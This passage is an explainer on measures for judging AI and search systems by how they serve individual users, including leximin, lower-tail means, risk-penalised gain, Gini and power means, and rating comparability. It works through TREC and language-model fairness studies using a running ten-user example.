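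Search engine researchers have worked on this problem for more than twenty years, largely because of query expansion, which adds related words to a search before running it. *Query Difficulty, Robustness, and Selective Application of Query Expansion* (2004) describes it as well known that query expansion raises average performance but hurts the worst queries. The paper therefore judges a system by both the mean over all queries and the mean over the worst *X*, which is a lower-tail mean.

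TREC, the series of public search tests, ran a Robust Track for systems that would fail less often. Voorhees (2004), in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Robust Track*, used 250 queries to examine how stable measures of poor performance were. The measures included these two:

- *Success at ten* is the share of queries with at least one relevant document among the first ten results. It is the share below a floor turned upside down.
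- *Area under the lower quartile* takes the worst query's score, then the mean of the worst two, then of the worst three, and so on up to the worst quarter. The final score is the average of these means, so the very worst queries count most.

A quarter of ten users rounds down to two people, so the lower-quartile area is 12.5 for A (the average of 10 and 15), 61.25 for B and 50 for C.

The track also tried a geometric mean, which gives extra weight to low scores. Voorhees (2005) reports in *Overview of the TREC 2005 Robust Retrieval Track* that it became the main measure the next year. Tomlinson (2006) was unconvinced, because the ordinary and geometric means both rose in all 22 experiments with a form of query expansion known to make results less reliable. Measures based on the first relevant result did show some gains in reliability. A measure that gives low scores extra weight can therefore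 still rise when a technique makes the failures worse, if the gains elsewhere are large enough.

Diaz (2024), in *Pessimistic Evaluation*, approached the choice of measure from the other end, by asking what values an evaluator might hold and which measures are consistent with them. The paper uses three tests. Suppose *u* and *v* are the utilities that two systems give to the same people:

- The *Pareto property*: if nobody is worse off under *u* and at least one person is better off, the measure must rank *u* higher.
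- *Average utilitarianism*: if the mean of *u* is higher than the mean of *v*, the measure must rank *u* higher.
- The *difference principle*: if the minimum of *u* is higher than the minimum of *v*, the measure must rank *u* higher.

The last of these comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people who didn't know which position they would occupy would choose the arrangement with the best worst outcome. (Whether they would, and whether it matters for ranking models, is a separate argument.)

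A measure can pass at most two of the three tests. Diaz compares a system with utilities of 1, 0 and 0 to one with 0.3 for everybody. The first ranks higher under average utilitarianism because its mean is higher, and the second ranks higher under the difference principle because its minimum is higher. The same conflict arises between models A and B.

| Measure | Pareto property | Average utilitarianism | Difference principle |
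| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | passes | passes | fails |
| Leximin | passes | fails | passes |
| Minimum | fails | fails | passes |
| Geometric mean | passes | fails | fails |
| Success at ten | fails | fails | fails |
| Area under the lower quartile | fails | fails | fails |
| Gini coefficient | fails | fails | fails |

The minimum fails the Pareto property because it depends only on the lowest utility. Diaz compares utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 with 1, 0.8 and 0.1. The first set is better for one person and worse for nobody, but the minimum is 0.1 in both. The median also fails, because raising the worst-off person's utility as far as the median doesn't change the median.

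The area under the lower quartile fails the Pareto property because nothing above the bottom quarter affects it. More surprisingly, it also fails the difference principle, although its whole purpose is to emphasise the worst results. Diaz's counterexample has eight people, so the bottom quarter is two:

| | Two lowest utilities | Mean of the two | Area under the lower quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
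| System 1 | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.0625 |
| System 2 | 0 and 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The other six utilities are the same in both systems. System 1 has the higher minimum, but system 2 has the larger area because the second-worst person's gain outweighs the worst-off person's loss. The table shows that the plain lower-tail mean fails in the same way. Worst-group scores and shares below a floor fail all three tests too, as the changes to model A suggest.

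Leximin satisfies both the difference principle and the Pareto property. It compares the minimums first, so it ranks the system with the higher minimum above the other, as the difference principle requires. If one person gains and nobody loses, every position in the sorted list is at least as high as before and at least one is higher. The first position where the old and new lists differ is therefore higher in the new list, so leximin ranks the new list higher, as the Pareto property requires.

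Measures can fail to reward a Pareto improvement, in which someone gains and nobody loses, but some failures are worse than others. After such a change, the minimum, median and lower-tail mean either rise or stay the same, so they never rank the better system lower. The Gini coefficient can get worse, which is a much more serious fault. Pareto improvements are rare in practice, so failing to reward them matters mainly because it leaves many systems tied.

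### How far leximin and the mean disagree

Diaz reports that in one track of TREC 2021, where systems ranked short passages of text, 83% of the submitted results tied on the minimum. Most search systems fail completely on at least one query, so their minimum is zero. Language models could also tie on the minimum if one participant gave every model the lowest possible rating. Leximin would then compare the models' next-lowest scores.

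Diaz tested how much the choice of measure affects real rankings, using results from 24 TREC tracks and three datasets of film, beer and book recommendations. The systems returned lists of documents or products, and none was a language model used as a chatbot or assistant. Diaz scored each list by average precision. Each track or dataset had between 5 and 110 sets of results to rank.

Diaz measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, τ is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

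In 18 of the 24 search tracks, the correlation between the leximin and mean rankings was between 0.2 and 0.6. The median across all 24 was about 0.48, which means the two rankings disagreed on roughly a quarter of pairs. One result fell from 6th by the mean to 36th by leximin, and another rose from 31st to 9th.

A low correlation with the mean does not by itself show that leximin measures something useful, since a random ordering would also have a low correlation. Diaz responds that leximin correlated more strongly with other measures of poor performance, generally at 0.5 to 0.9. But those measures depend on many of the same bad queries. Most tracks had fewer than 100 queries, so one unlucky query could shift several measures together, and sampling error may explain part of the disagreement with the mean.

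The search tracks also have one utility per query, not per user. The three recommendation datasets are closer to what a user-level evaluation of language models would look like, because each utility belongs to a person, and there the two rankings agreed much more:

| Dataset | Users | Systems | Correlation of leximin with the mean | Correlation of leximin with leximax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
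| Films (MovieLens) | 6,005 | 21 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Beers (BeerAdvocate) | 17,564 | 21 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Books (LibraryThing) | 7,227 | 21 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

*Leximax* reverses leximin by comparing the best-served users first, then the second best, and so on. In most of the search tracks the two measures had little correlation, as low as −0.08. In the recommendation data they largely agreed, which suggests that the better systems there were better for both well-served and badly served users. When one system is better at every level, it doesn't matter much which part of the distribution we measure.

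All 21 systems tied on the minimum in each dataset, almost certainly at zero. This suggests that leximin was first counting complete failures, because the system with fewer zeros has the higher utility at the first position where the lists differ. With thousands of users and many zeros, a rule designed around the single worst-served person therefore works much like measuring the share of users below a floor.

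When utilities can take only two values, such as 0 and 1, leximin and the mean always give the same ranking, since both favour the system with fewer zeros. An evaluator who has only one thumbs-up or thumbs-down from each user therefore gains nothing by switching from the mean to leximin. When Diaz rounded the scores from the 2004 Robust Track more and more heavily, the leximin ranking gradually approached the ranking by the mean.

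Diaz also proposes a compromise called *smoothed leximin*. Instead of comparing one position at a time, it compares the sum of the lowest *k* utilities. If the sums are equal, it moves up one place and compares the next *k*, from the second lowest onwards. With *k* = 1 this is ordinary leximin, and with *k* equal to the number of users it is the mean. In the ten-user example, B beats A for every *k* from 1 to 7:

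| k | Sum of A's lowest k | Sum of B's lowest k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 | 30 | 125 |
| 4 | 195 | 260 |
| 7 | 460 | 470 |
| 8 | 550 | 545 |
| 10 | 740 | 695 |

The first comparison in smoothed leximin is therefore a lower-tail mean, and the later ones break ties using better-served users. Unlike the lower-tail mean, smoothed leximin satisfies the Pareto property, but it can violate the difference principle whenever *k* is more than 1. Diaz's example compares two sets of utilities for three people: 0.1 each, or 0.25, 0.25 and 0. With *k* = 2, the second set ranks higher because its two lowest utilities add up to 0.25 rather than 0.2, even though its worst-off person has a utility of 0.

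In the Robust Track data, increasing *k* moved the ranking smoothly from leximin towards the mean. An evaluator who thinks leximin puts too much weight on one person can choose a larger *k*, but the method has no rule for choosing the value. Diaz presents leximin as a measure to report alongside the mean.

### Comparing two models user by user

Except for the worst-group score, none of the measures so far depend on which user has which utility. Suppose a company replaces model B with a model that has the same ten utilities in reverse order, so that user 1 gets 60 and user 10 gets 75. The minimum, median, lower-tail mean and share below the floor are the same for both models, and leximin ranks them equally. But three users are worse off by 10 to 15 points, three are better off by the same amounts, and four notice no change.

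A *helped-hurt histogram* keeps track of the individuals. For each user (or query) it takes the change in utility from the old system to the new one, then counts how many changes fall into each range. For a switch from B to A it looks like this:

| Change in utility | Number of users |
| --- | --- |
| Loss of 41 to 50 | 2 |
| Loss of 1 to 40 | 0 |
| Gain of 1 to 10 | 0 |
| Gain of 11 to 20 | 8 |

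*Reducing the Risk of Query Expansion via Robust Constrained Optimization* (Collins-Thompson, 2009) used histograms of this kind, called robustness histograms, to study query expansion on 700 queries from six collections. The paper compared a strong standard method with a more cautious version that added fewer words, or none, when expansion looked risky. The cautious version almost eliminated the worst failures, in which a query lost more than 60% of its average precision, and kept most of the large gains.

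The cautious method reduced harm without lowering the average. On the TREC 1&2 collection, the standard method raised mean average precision by 31.9% over no expansion, and the cautious one raised it by 33.2%. On the queries that expansion hurt, the standard method lost 117 relevant documents from the top 20 results, and the cautious one lost 27. This is encouraging for developers who assume that protecting some users must make results worse for others. However, the researchers could safely fall back on the original query, and a company training a new language model may not have a similar option.

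Collins-Thompson also condensed each histogram into a *robustness index*, the number of queries helped minus the number hurt, divided by the total. On one collection of web pages, the standard method raised the mean by 5.2%, which was not statistically significant, and hurt slightly more queries than it helped, giving an index of −0.027. The cautious version raised the mean by 14.0%, which was significant, and had an index of 0.270.

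The index is less informative than the histogram because, like a win rate, it ignores the size of each change. With one vote per user and no ties, it is the win rate on a different scale. Switching from B to A helps eight users and hurts two, so A's win rate of 80% against B becomes an index of 0.6.

*Risk-penalised gain* does take account of size, and counts losses more heavily than gains. As *On The Pluses and Minuses of Risk* recounts, Wang and colleagues proposed the measure, and the TREC Web Track used it in 2013 and 2014. Collins-Thompson, Bennett and colleagues (2014), in *TREC 2013 Web Track Overview*, define it relative to a baseline system. If *G* is the sum of all gains over the baseline, *L* is the sum of all losses (as a positive number) and *N* is the number of queries or users, then

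risk-penalised gain = (G − (1 + α) × L) / N

The number α, which is zero or more, sets how much extra weight losses receive. At α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary difference in means, and at α = 1 losses count double.

With B as the baseline, A's gains of 140 and losses of 95 give a risk-penalised gain of 4.5 at α = 0. At α = 1 it falls to (140 − 190) / 10 = −5. It reaches zero at α ≈ 0.47, so an evaluator who weights losses one and a half times as heavily as gains would keep B.

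If A is the baseline, the gains and losses swap, and switching to B scores (95 − 280) / 10 = −18.5 at α = 1. The measure therefore favours keeping whichever model is already in use, and does so more strongly when that model is A. It penalizes losses regardless of how well a user was served before, so users 9 and 10 benefit only if the current model already serves them well.

The choice of baseline made a large difference in the 2014 Web Track. *TREC 2014 Web Track Overview* (Collins-Thompson, Macdonald and colleagues, 2015) reports scores for 12 sets of results against baselines from two search engines, Indri and Terrier, with α = 5, so that losses counted six times as much as gains. One set came first against Indri, at −0.017, but ninth against Terrier, at −0.256. All 12 scored below zero against both baselines, so a set copied from either baseline would have scored zero against it and ranked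 first.

One way to remove the dependence on the baseline is to calculate the score in both directions and subtract. Diaz shows that this also removes the extra weight on losses. In one direction the score is (G − (1 + α)L) / N. In the other, every gain becomes a loss and every loss a gain, so the score is (L − (1 + α)G) / N. Subtracting the second from the first gives

(2 + α) × (G − L) / N

and (G − L) / N is the difference between the two means. For A and B at α = 1, the calculation is −5 − (−18.5) = 13.5, which is three times 4.5. Changing α stretches or shrinks the result but can't change its sign, so the symmetric version always ranks two models in the same order as the mean.

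## What do inequality measures reward?

Unlike worst-case measures, which depend on how low utilities fall, inequality measures depend on how far apart they are. Economists developed most inequality measures to compare incomes, and researchers have since used them to check whether software treats people equally. These measures don't reflect how well anyone is served. They seem well suited to detecting the gap in model A, which serves eight users very well and two very badly, but in the ten-user example all the usual ones rank model C first.

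### Measuring the gaps

The *Gini coefficient* is the average gap in utility between pairs of users, divided by twice the mean utility. For A, pairing each of the ten users with every user, including themselves, gives 100 pairs. The average gap is 27.2 points and twice the mean is 148, so the coefficient is 27.2 / 148 = 0.184. It is 0 when everyone has the same utility and approaches 1 when one user in a very large population has all of it.

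The *standard deviation* is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, and the *coefficient of variation* is the standard deviation divided by the mean. *Generalised entropy* is a family of measures with an adjustable number α (other than 0 or 1). If μ is the mean utility of *N* users, it equals

[(u₁/μ)^α + … + (u_N/μ)^α − N] / (N × α × (α − 1))

At α = 2 this is half the square of the coefficient of variation.

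| Measure (0 is perfect equality) | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gini coefficient | 0.184 | 0.037 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 29.9 | 4.7 | 0 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.404 | 0.068 | 0 |
| Generalised entropy, α = 2 | 0.082 | 0.002 | 0 |

The standard deviation is in points, and the other three measures are ratios. If A's developer halved every user's utility, the standard deviation would also halve and A would look fairer, while the ratios would stay the same. If the developer took five points from every user, the standard deviation wouldn't change and the Gini coefficient would rise to 0.197. So the ratios at least don't reward making everyone worse off by the same amount or the same proportion.

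Generalised entropy has the advantage of splitting exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. At α = 2, the between-group part is

[(N₁/N) × (μ₁ − μ)² + (N₂/N) × (μ₂ − μ)² + …] / (2μ²)

where group 1 has N₁ users with mean μ₁, and so on. The within-group part has the same form, with each group's variance (the square of its standard deviation) in place of the squared difference. In the ten-user example, the gap between the majority and the minority accounts for 97% of A's inequality and 55% of B's much smaller total. If we instead divide the users into odd and even numbers, the between-group share for A drops to 0.4%. A low share may therefore mean only that the evaluator chose the wrong groups.

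*SD-QA* (Faisal, Keshava and colleagues, 2021) used this split to test systems that answer spoken questions, with more than 68,000 recordings from 255 speakers of 24 dialects in five languages. Dialect affected the first step, in which software transcribes the question. The transcription error rate for Kiswahili was over a fifth lower for Kenyan speakers than for Tanzanian ones.

Faisal and colleagues treat each question as an individual, so their within-group part combines differences between speakers with differences in question difficulty. If every answer were either right or wrong, total inequality at α = 2 would be (1 − p) / (2p), where *p* is the share of right answers. The total would then depend only on the mean, although the between-group part would still be useful. The Gini coefficient has the same problem, because it equals 1 − p for right-or-wrong scores.

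### Levelling down

All ten users get more from B than from C, yet C scores better on every measure in the table above. The developer of A could also, without helping any user, cut A's Gini coefficient from 0.184 to 0.047, close to B's, by capping everyone's utility at 20.

Philosophers call this *levelling down*. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that it is common in software designed to be fair. The paper is concerned with cases where the better-served group loses and the other group gains nothing. Replacing B with C is levelling down in this sense, but replacing A with B is not, because users 9 and 10 gain 45 and 50 points.

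Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers can start by flagging more borderline Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. At some point, flagging more patients would reduce accuracy too much, and a gap may remain. The developers can still close it by flagging fewer white patients, but this leaves more white patients with undetected cancers and benefits no Black patients.

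Automated fairness methods tend to do this because they are usually set to equalise some rate while keeping accuracy as high as possible. Changing decisions on borderline cases reduces accuracy least, and both groups have such cases, so the most accurate solution raises one group's rate and lowers the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found this pattern in both. They also cite an analysis of computer vision in which most methods narrowed the gap while lowering the average detection rate for every group.

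Choosing the model with the smallest gap between groups can have the same effect on users as altering a model's answers to narrow the gap. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept gap measures as a warning that groups are being treated differently, but object to using them to decide which model to deploy. They also point out that a single gap figure doesn't show whether a method helped one group or harmed the other, while separate scores for each group would.

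The objection is strongest against people who value only equality, and Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that few egalitarians do. Most also care how well off people are, so they can regret the inequality in B and still prefer B to C. In practice, an evaluation can reflect both concerns by reporting the gap beside a measure of level, such as the mean or the minimum. Readers would then see that C is perfectly equal with a mean of 50, while B is slightly unequal with a mean of 69.5.

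*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) similarly treats equality between groups as a check for structural injustice. It adds that changing what has to be equal doesn't remove the danger. Under A, for example, all of the majority and none of the minority are above a floor of 40. A rule requiring the same share of each group to clear the floor would be satisfied if nobody cleared it.

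*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) proposes a firmer safeguard that requires equality and also sets a minimum for each group. If the minimums are the group means under B, 71.25 for the majority and 62.5 for the minority, C fails for both groups, as it should. But if A is the current model and its group means become the minimums, B also fails, because the majority would drop from 88.75 to 71.25. The safeguard prevents levelling down, but minimums based on the current model can also protect an advantage that exists at other users' expense.

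Faisal and colleagues cite John Rawls in support of narrowing the gap between dialects. His difference principle is a poor fit, because it permits a gap that benefits the worst-off, and B is better than C by that standard.

### The gap beside the level in published results

Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) made early use of a gap measure on chatbots in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* They gave models 200 of a person's answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and had them predict that person's other answers. To measure how unevenly accurate a model was, the paper's *inequity index* takes the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups for each of 13 characteristics, such as income, and averages the results.

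| Model | Accuracy | Inequity index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.7% | 1.94 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 2.55 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 63.7% | 2.87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.7% | 3.14 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 55.9% | 3.19 |

These models are long out of date, but the table shows when the index helps. Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o had the same accuracy, so Llama's lower index is a good reason to prefer it. GPT-4o-mini and Claude are harder to compare because Claude was more accurate on average but less equal. If the index is roughly the standard deviation for a typical characteristic, a group one standard deviation below average had an accuracy of about 58% with GPT-4o-mini and nearly 62% with Claude, so Claude was probably better even for groups it served relatively badly.

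Random guessing would score close to zero on the index, the best possible result, because it would be right about 45% of the time for every group. But a model can be both inaccurate and unequal, as Mixtral was, with the lowest accuracy of the ten models tested and the second-highest index.

There is a clearer case of the gap and the level moving in opposite directions in work on *federated* training, where each group keeps its own data and sends a central server only scores for the model's answers. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, treat countries as the groups. In one task, a model has to rank the possible answers to a survey question by how popular they are in each country. Another model predicts the correct ranking, and the score runs from 0 to 1. For each question, they take the coefficient of variation of the countries' scores and calculate

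fairness index = 1 / (1 + (coefficient of variation)²)

The index is 1 when all countries have the same score. It is averaged over questions and reported with the mean score and the lowest country's score. The results below are for two small models before and after fine-tuning on the most common answer across all countries.

| Model | Fairness index | Mean score | Lowest country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
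| Gemma-2-2B, before | 0.827 | 0.461 | 0.434 |
| Gemma-2-2B, after | 0.831 | 0.339 | 0.329 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before | 0.846 | 0.363 | 0.351 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, after | 0.824 | 0.461 | 0.450 |

Fine-tuning cut the score of Gemma's worst-served country by about a quarter, but the index rose slightly. It raised the score of Llama's worst-served country by 28%, but the index fell. An evaluator who relied on the index alone would have chosen the wrong version both times. The index changed so little that a reader might reasonably have called the versions equally fair, but they would still have missed the changes in the worst-served countries' scores.

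The index can also rise while the gap between countries widens. When Gemma predicted what share of people would choose each answer, the full training method raised the index from 0.939 to 0.999, but the difference between the mean and the lowest country's score grew from 0.010 to 0.018 (both scores rose a lot). This is possible because the index compares countries on one question at a time. Suppose one country scores 1 on half the questions and 0 on the rest, and a second country does the reverse. The index is only 0.5, although both countries have the same average. A low index may therefore mean that different countries score lowest on different questions, which is less worrying than the same country scoring lowest every time.

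The training method in *APPA* gives more weight to countries with low past scores. A country that has scored 0.1 lower than another gets about 2.7 times the other's weight. On the ranking task, Gemma's lowest-scoring country scored 0.461 with this method, compared with 0.359 with training on the plain average.

An earlier study by the same team found the opposite. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, compared four ways of combining the countries' scores during training, on the same survey data and the same Gemma model:

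| Training target | Fairness index | Mean score | Lowest country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra weight on low-scoring countries | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Best-served country | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Worst-served country | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The text of the 2025 paper gives 0.61 as the weighted method's worst-country score, but the results table lists 0.61 as the mean. In the table, plain averaging had the highest worst-country score. The margins are small and the two versions of the weighted method differ in details, so the safest conclusion is that the method hasn't yet been shown to help the worst-served country.

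Training on the worst-served country's score did not produce the highest worst-country score in either Gemma comparison. An evaluator can therefore judge models by their worst-country score without assuming that developers should train on it.

### One number for level and equality

Reporting the mean and the gap separately doesn't rank the models when one has the higher mean and another the smaller gap. Some measures combine the mean and inequality into a single score. The simplest is the mean multiplied by (1 − Gini), which gives 60.4 for A, 66.95 for B and 50 for C.

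This product is an average of users' utilities, weighted by rank. With ten users, the worst-served user's utility has a weight of 19%, the next 17%, and so on down to 1% for the best-served user. Every weight is positive, so the product rises whenever any user gains. It therefore satisfies the Pareto property, which the Gini coefficient violates.

The geometric mean multiplies the *N* utilities together and takes the *N*th root. It gives 61.4 for A, 69.3 for B and 50 for C. It responds to proportional changes, so doubling user 10's utility from 10 to 20 has the same effect as doubling someone else's from 45 to 90.

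The four possible improvements to model A from the previous section affect these measures differently:

| Measure | A now | User 10 from 10 to 18 | User 9 from 20 to 60 | Users 6 and 7 from 85 to 90 | User 1 from 95 to 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gini coefficient | 0.184 | 0.172 | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.189 |
| Mean × (1 − Gini) | 60.4 | 61.9 | 67.2 | 61.6 | 60.45 |
| Geometric mean | 61.4 | 65.1 | 68.5 | 62.1 | 61.7 |

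The Gini coefficient gets worse when user 1 gains, although nobody loses. Both combined measures rise in all four cases, and they rise most for user 9's 40-point gain. User 10's 8-point gain raises the product only slightly more than five-point gains for users 6 and 7 do. It raises the geometric mean about five times as much as those gains do, because it increases user 10's utility by 80%.

Very low scores can dominate the geometric mean. If user 10's utility fell from 10 to 1, A's geometric mean would drop from 61.4 to 48.8, below C's. If user 10's utility fell to zero, A's geometric mean would be zero, whatever the other users' scores. The measure therefore makes sense only on a scale with a true zero.

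*Power means* let the evaluator choose how much low utilities count. The formula is

M(p) = [(u₁^p + … + u_N^p) / N]^(1/p)

At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary mean. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the minimum as *p* approaches negative infinity.

| p | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (mean) | 74 | 69.5 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 68.8 | 69.4 | 50 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 61.4 | 69.3 | 50 |
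| −1 | 41.6 | 69.2 | 50 |
| −5 | 15.8 | 68.5 | 50 |
| Limit (minimum) | 10 | 60 | 50 |

B ranks above A when *p* is below about 0.55, so a modest preference for helping badly served users is enough to put B first. Even C ranks above A when *p* is below about −0.6.

The economist Anthony Atkinson gave this family an interpretation that makes *p* easier to choose. M(p) is the level of utility that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. The *Atkinson index* is 1 − M(p) / mean, the share of the mean that an evaluator would give up to have everyone served equally. At *p* = 0 it is 17% for A and 0.2% for B. The index alone ranks C first, as the other inequality measures do. Multiplying the mean by (1 − index) gives back the power mean.

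*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses this family to decide whose opinions developers should collect. Its method starts with an AI system's predictions of which of two answers each person would prefer, then replaces 20% of them with people's actual choices. A person's utility here is the accuracy of the resulting labels, which does not directly measure their satisfaction with a model. The method picks the questions that would most increase the sum of (utility + 0.5)^ρ / ρ, where ρ plays the role of *p* above and the added 0.5 stops utilities near zero from dominating. The main experiments used fictional user profiles with synthetic preferences.

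Lowering ρ from 1 to −5, with everyone weighted equally, raised the mean utility of the worst-served tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points. The effect was small partly because utilities in the African profiles were already close together. Before any collection, mean utility was about 82% overall and 77% for the worst-served tenth. At ρ = −5, an improvement for someone at 77% counts only about 25% more than the same improvement for someone at 82%. ρ matters much more for Model A, whose utilities range from 10 to 95.

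The parameter ρ had more effect when Ding and colleagues also doubled the weight on a randomly chosen tenth of the profiles. With ρ at 1, doubling the weight raised that group's utility by 9 to 10 points, but the overall mean and the utility of the worst-served tenth both fell. Lowering ρ to −5 then raised the worst-served tenth's utility by 1.16 to 1.54 points. Because the favoured group was chosen at random, favouring it was a different aim from helping the worst-served profiles.

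The differences nearly disappeared after training language models on the labels. On two collections of profiles, four settings of the weights and ρ produced results within 0.13 points of one another. The method beat choosing questions at random by at least 0.37 points. In this experiment, collecting informative answers mattered more than the exact formula for valuing them.

### When the measures must agree

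The choice of measure doesn't always matter. If we sort the utilities under B and C from lowest to highest, B is ahead at every position, from 60 against 50 at the bottom to 75 against 50 at the top. Economists call this *first-order stochastic dominance*. Any measure that ignores which user is which, and never falls when someone gains, must give B a score at least as high as C's, because we can turn C's list into B's by raising one utility at a time. The mean, median, minimum, leximin and all the power means respect dominance, but the Gini coefficient, standard deviation and generalised entropy don't.

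Inequality measures can all favour the worse model. Whether they agree depends on the *Lorenz curve*, which shows the share of total utility that goes to the worst-served 10% of users, the worst-served 20%, and so on. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between this curve and the straight line of perfect equality. The worst-served 20% get 4% of the total under A, 18% under B and 20% under C. C's curve is above B's everywhere, and B's is above A's, so every ratio measure that improves when utility moves from a better-served user to a worse-served one ranks C first, B second and A third. Reporting three such measures does not strengthen the case for C, because none of them takes account of how much utility users get.

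Adding up the utilities from the lowest up, without dividing by the total, makes the comparison reflect the level of utility again. Suppose a new model, E, gives every user 70. It doesn't dominate B in the first sense, because B gives three users 75. But the lowest utility is 70 under E and 60 under B, the lowest two add up to 140 and 125, and E's sum remains higher at every step up to the full totals of 700 and 695. Economists call this *generalised Lorenz dominance*. It means that E has the higher lower-tail mean whatever share of users the evaluator picks. E therefore ranks above B on every measure that treats users alike, rises when someone gains and never falls when utility moves from a better-served user to a worse-served one. These measures include the mean × (1 − Gini) and every power mean with *p* at or below 1.

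Neither model A nor model B passes this test against the other, because B's running total is higher for the first seven users and A's is higher from the eighth onwards. Reasonable measures can therefore disagree about which model is better. A power mean with *p* = 0.9 ranks A higher and one with *p* = 0 ranks B higher, though both reward every gain and penalize inequality.

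## Can one user's satisfaction be compared with another's?

User 10 rates model B at 60 and user 1 rates it at 75. B may serve user 10 worse, as the ten-user example has assumed so far, or user 10 may just rate more harshly. How much this ambiguity matters depends on the measure.

### What each measure needs from the ratings

The economist Amartya Sen worked out which ways of combining people's welfare make sense, depending on what we can compare between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparisons of levels (under B, is user 10 worse off than user 1?), of units (would user 10 lose more from a switch to A than user 1 would gain?) and against a zero point (is user 10 above or below some fixed level?).

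We can find out what must be comparable between users for a measure to work by rescaling the ratings and seeing whether the ranking of models changes. Suppose user 1 is generous and adds 50 points to every score. Without those points, user 1's ratings are 45 for A, 25 for B and 0 for C. Every model's mean falls by 5, so the ranking by mean stays the same. The minimums become 10, 25 and 0, which moves C from second place to last. Ranking models by their minimum therefore requires users' rating levels to be comparable, which ranking by mean does not.

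The mean instead requires comparable units. A has the higher mean because the majority's gains of 140 points outweigh the minority's losses of 95. If a point from users 9 and 10 stood for 1.5 times as much satisfaction as a point from anyone else, their losses would count as 142.5 and B would have the higher mean.

Applying the same increasing function to everyone's ratings can also change the ranking by mean, but never the ranking by minimum or leximin. For example, replacing every rating with ten times its square root leaves 0 and 100 unchanged but moves B's mean (83.3) just ahead of A's (83.0).

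| Measure | Rescaling that never changes its ranking of models | What users' ratings must share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Win rate, if users always choose what they prefer | Any that keeps each user's order of preference | Nothing |
| Mean | Adding a different constant for each user | The size of a point |
| Minimum, leximin | Any that keeps the order, if it is the same for everyone | Levels |
| Share below a floor | Any that keeps each user's order and the floor | The floor |
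| Lower-tail mean, worst-group score, standard deviation | Adding one constant for everyone | Levels and the size of a point |
| Gini coefficient, most power means | Multiplying everyone's ratings by one positive number | Levels, the size of a point and a true zero |
| Geometric mean | Multiplying each user's ratings by a different positive number | A true zero |

Blackorby and Bossert's *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2004) surveys the formal results for the mean, the minimum, leximin and many power means. The other rows follow from the formulas.

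### Inequality without a true zero

A slider from 0 to 100 at least has a bottom end, but the scores of a reward model usually don't. Developers typically train reward models on choices between pairs of answers, so, as with Bradley-Terry scores, the zero is arbitrary and many scores may be negative. Adding a constant to every score doesn't affect which model has the higher mean, but it does affect the Gini coefficient:

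| Constant added to every utility | Mean, A | Mean, B | Gini, A | Gini, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +100 | 174 | 169.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 74 | 69.5 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| −60 | 14 | 9.5 | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| −69 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 5.10 |
| −70 | 4 | −0.5 | 3.40 | −5.10 |

Subtracting 69 makes B look less equal than A, and subtracting 70 gives B a negative Gini coefficient, which has no sensible meaning. Neither subtraction changes any user's preferences, so a Gini coefficient calculated from raw reward scores is arbitrary.

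The mean multiplied by (1 − Gini) avoids the problem, even though it includes the Gini coefficient. It equals the mean minus half the average gap between users, so adding a constant to every user's score raises every model's result by the same amount.

Adding the same constant to every user's reward doesn't change a ranking by the minimum either. But if a developer fits a separate reward function to each user's choices, each function can be shifted by a different constant and still fit equally well. Shirali and colleagues prove that a weighted sum of users' rewards, with or without an added constant, is then the only combination that always leads to the same best policy, whichever of the equally well-fitting rewards the developer uses. A minimum or leximin ranking built on such rewards could change each time the developer refits them.

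### Strict raters and badly served users

People can use the same rating scale differently. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) describes one person who scores everything between 0 and 10 and another who scores everything between 90 and 100. Survey researchers have also long reported cultural differences in response style, with people in some countries favouring the ends of a scale and people in others the middle. If one country is the worst-scoring group, its low score could therefore partly reflect how people there fill in questionnaires.

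Differences in how strictly users rate don't affect a ranking of models by mean if everyone rates every model. But real data have gaps, and a model that happens to be rated by more of the strict users gets a lower mean. Strictness can distort measures of the lower tail even when the data are complete. If a user gives three models 20, 15 and 10, you can't tell from the ratings whether the user judged good answers harshly or terrible answers fairly.

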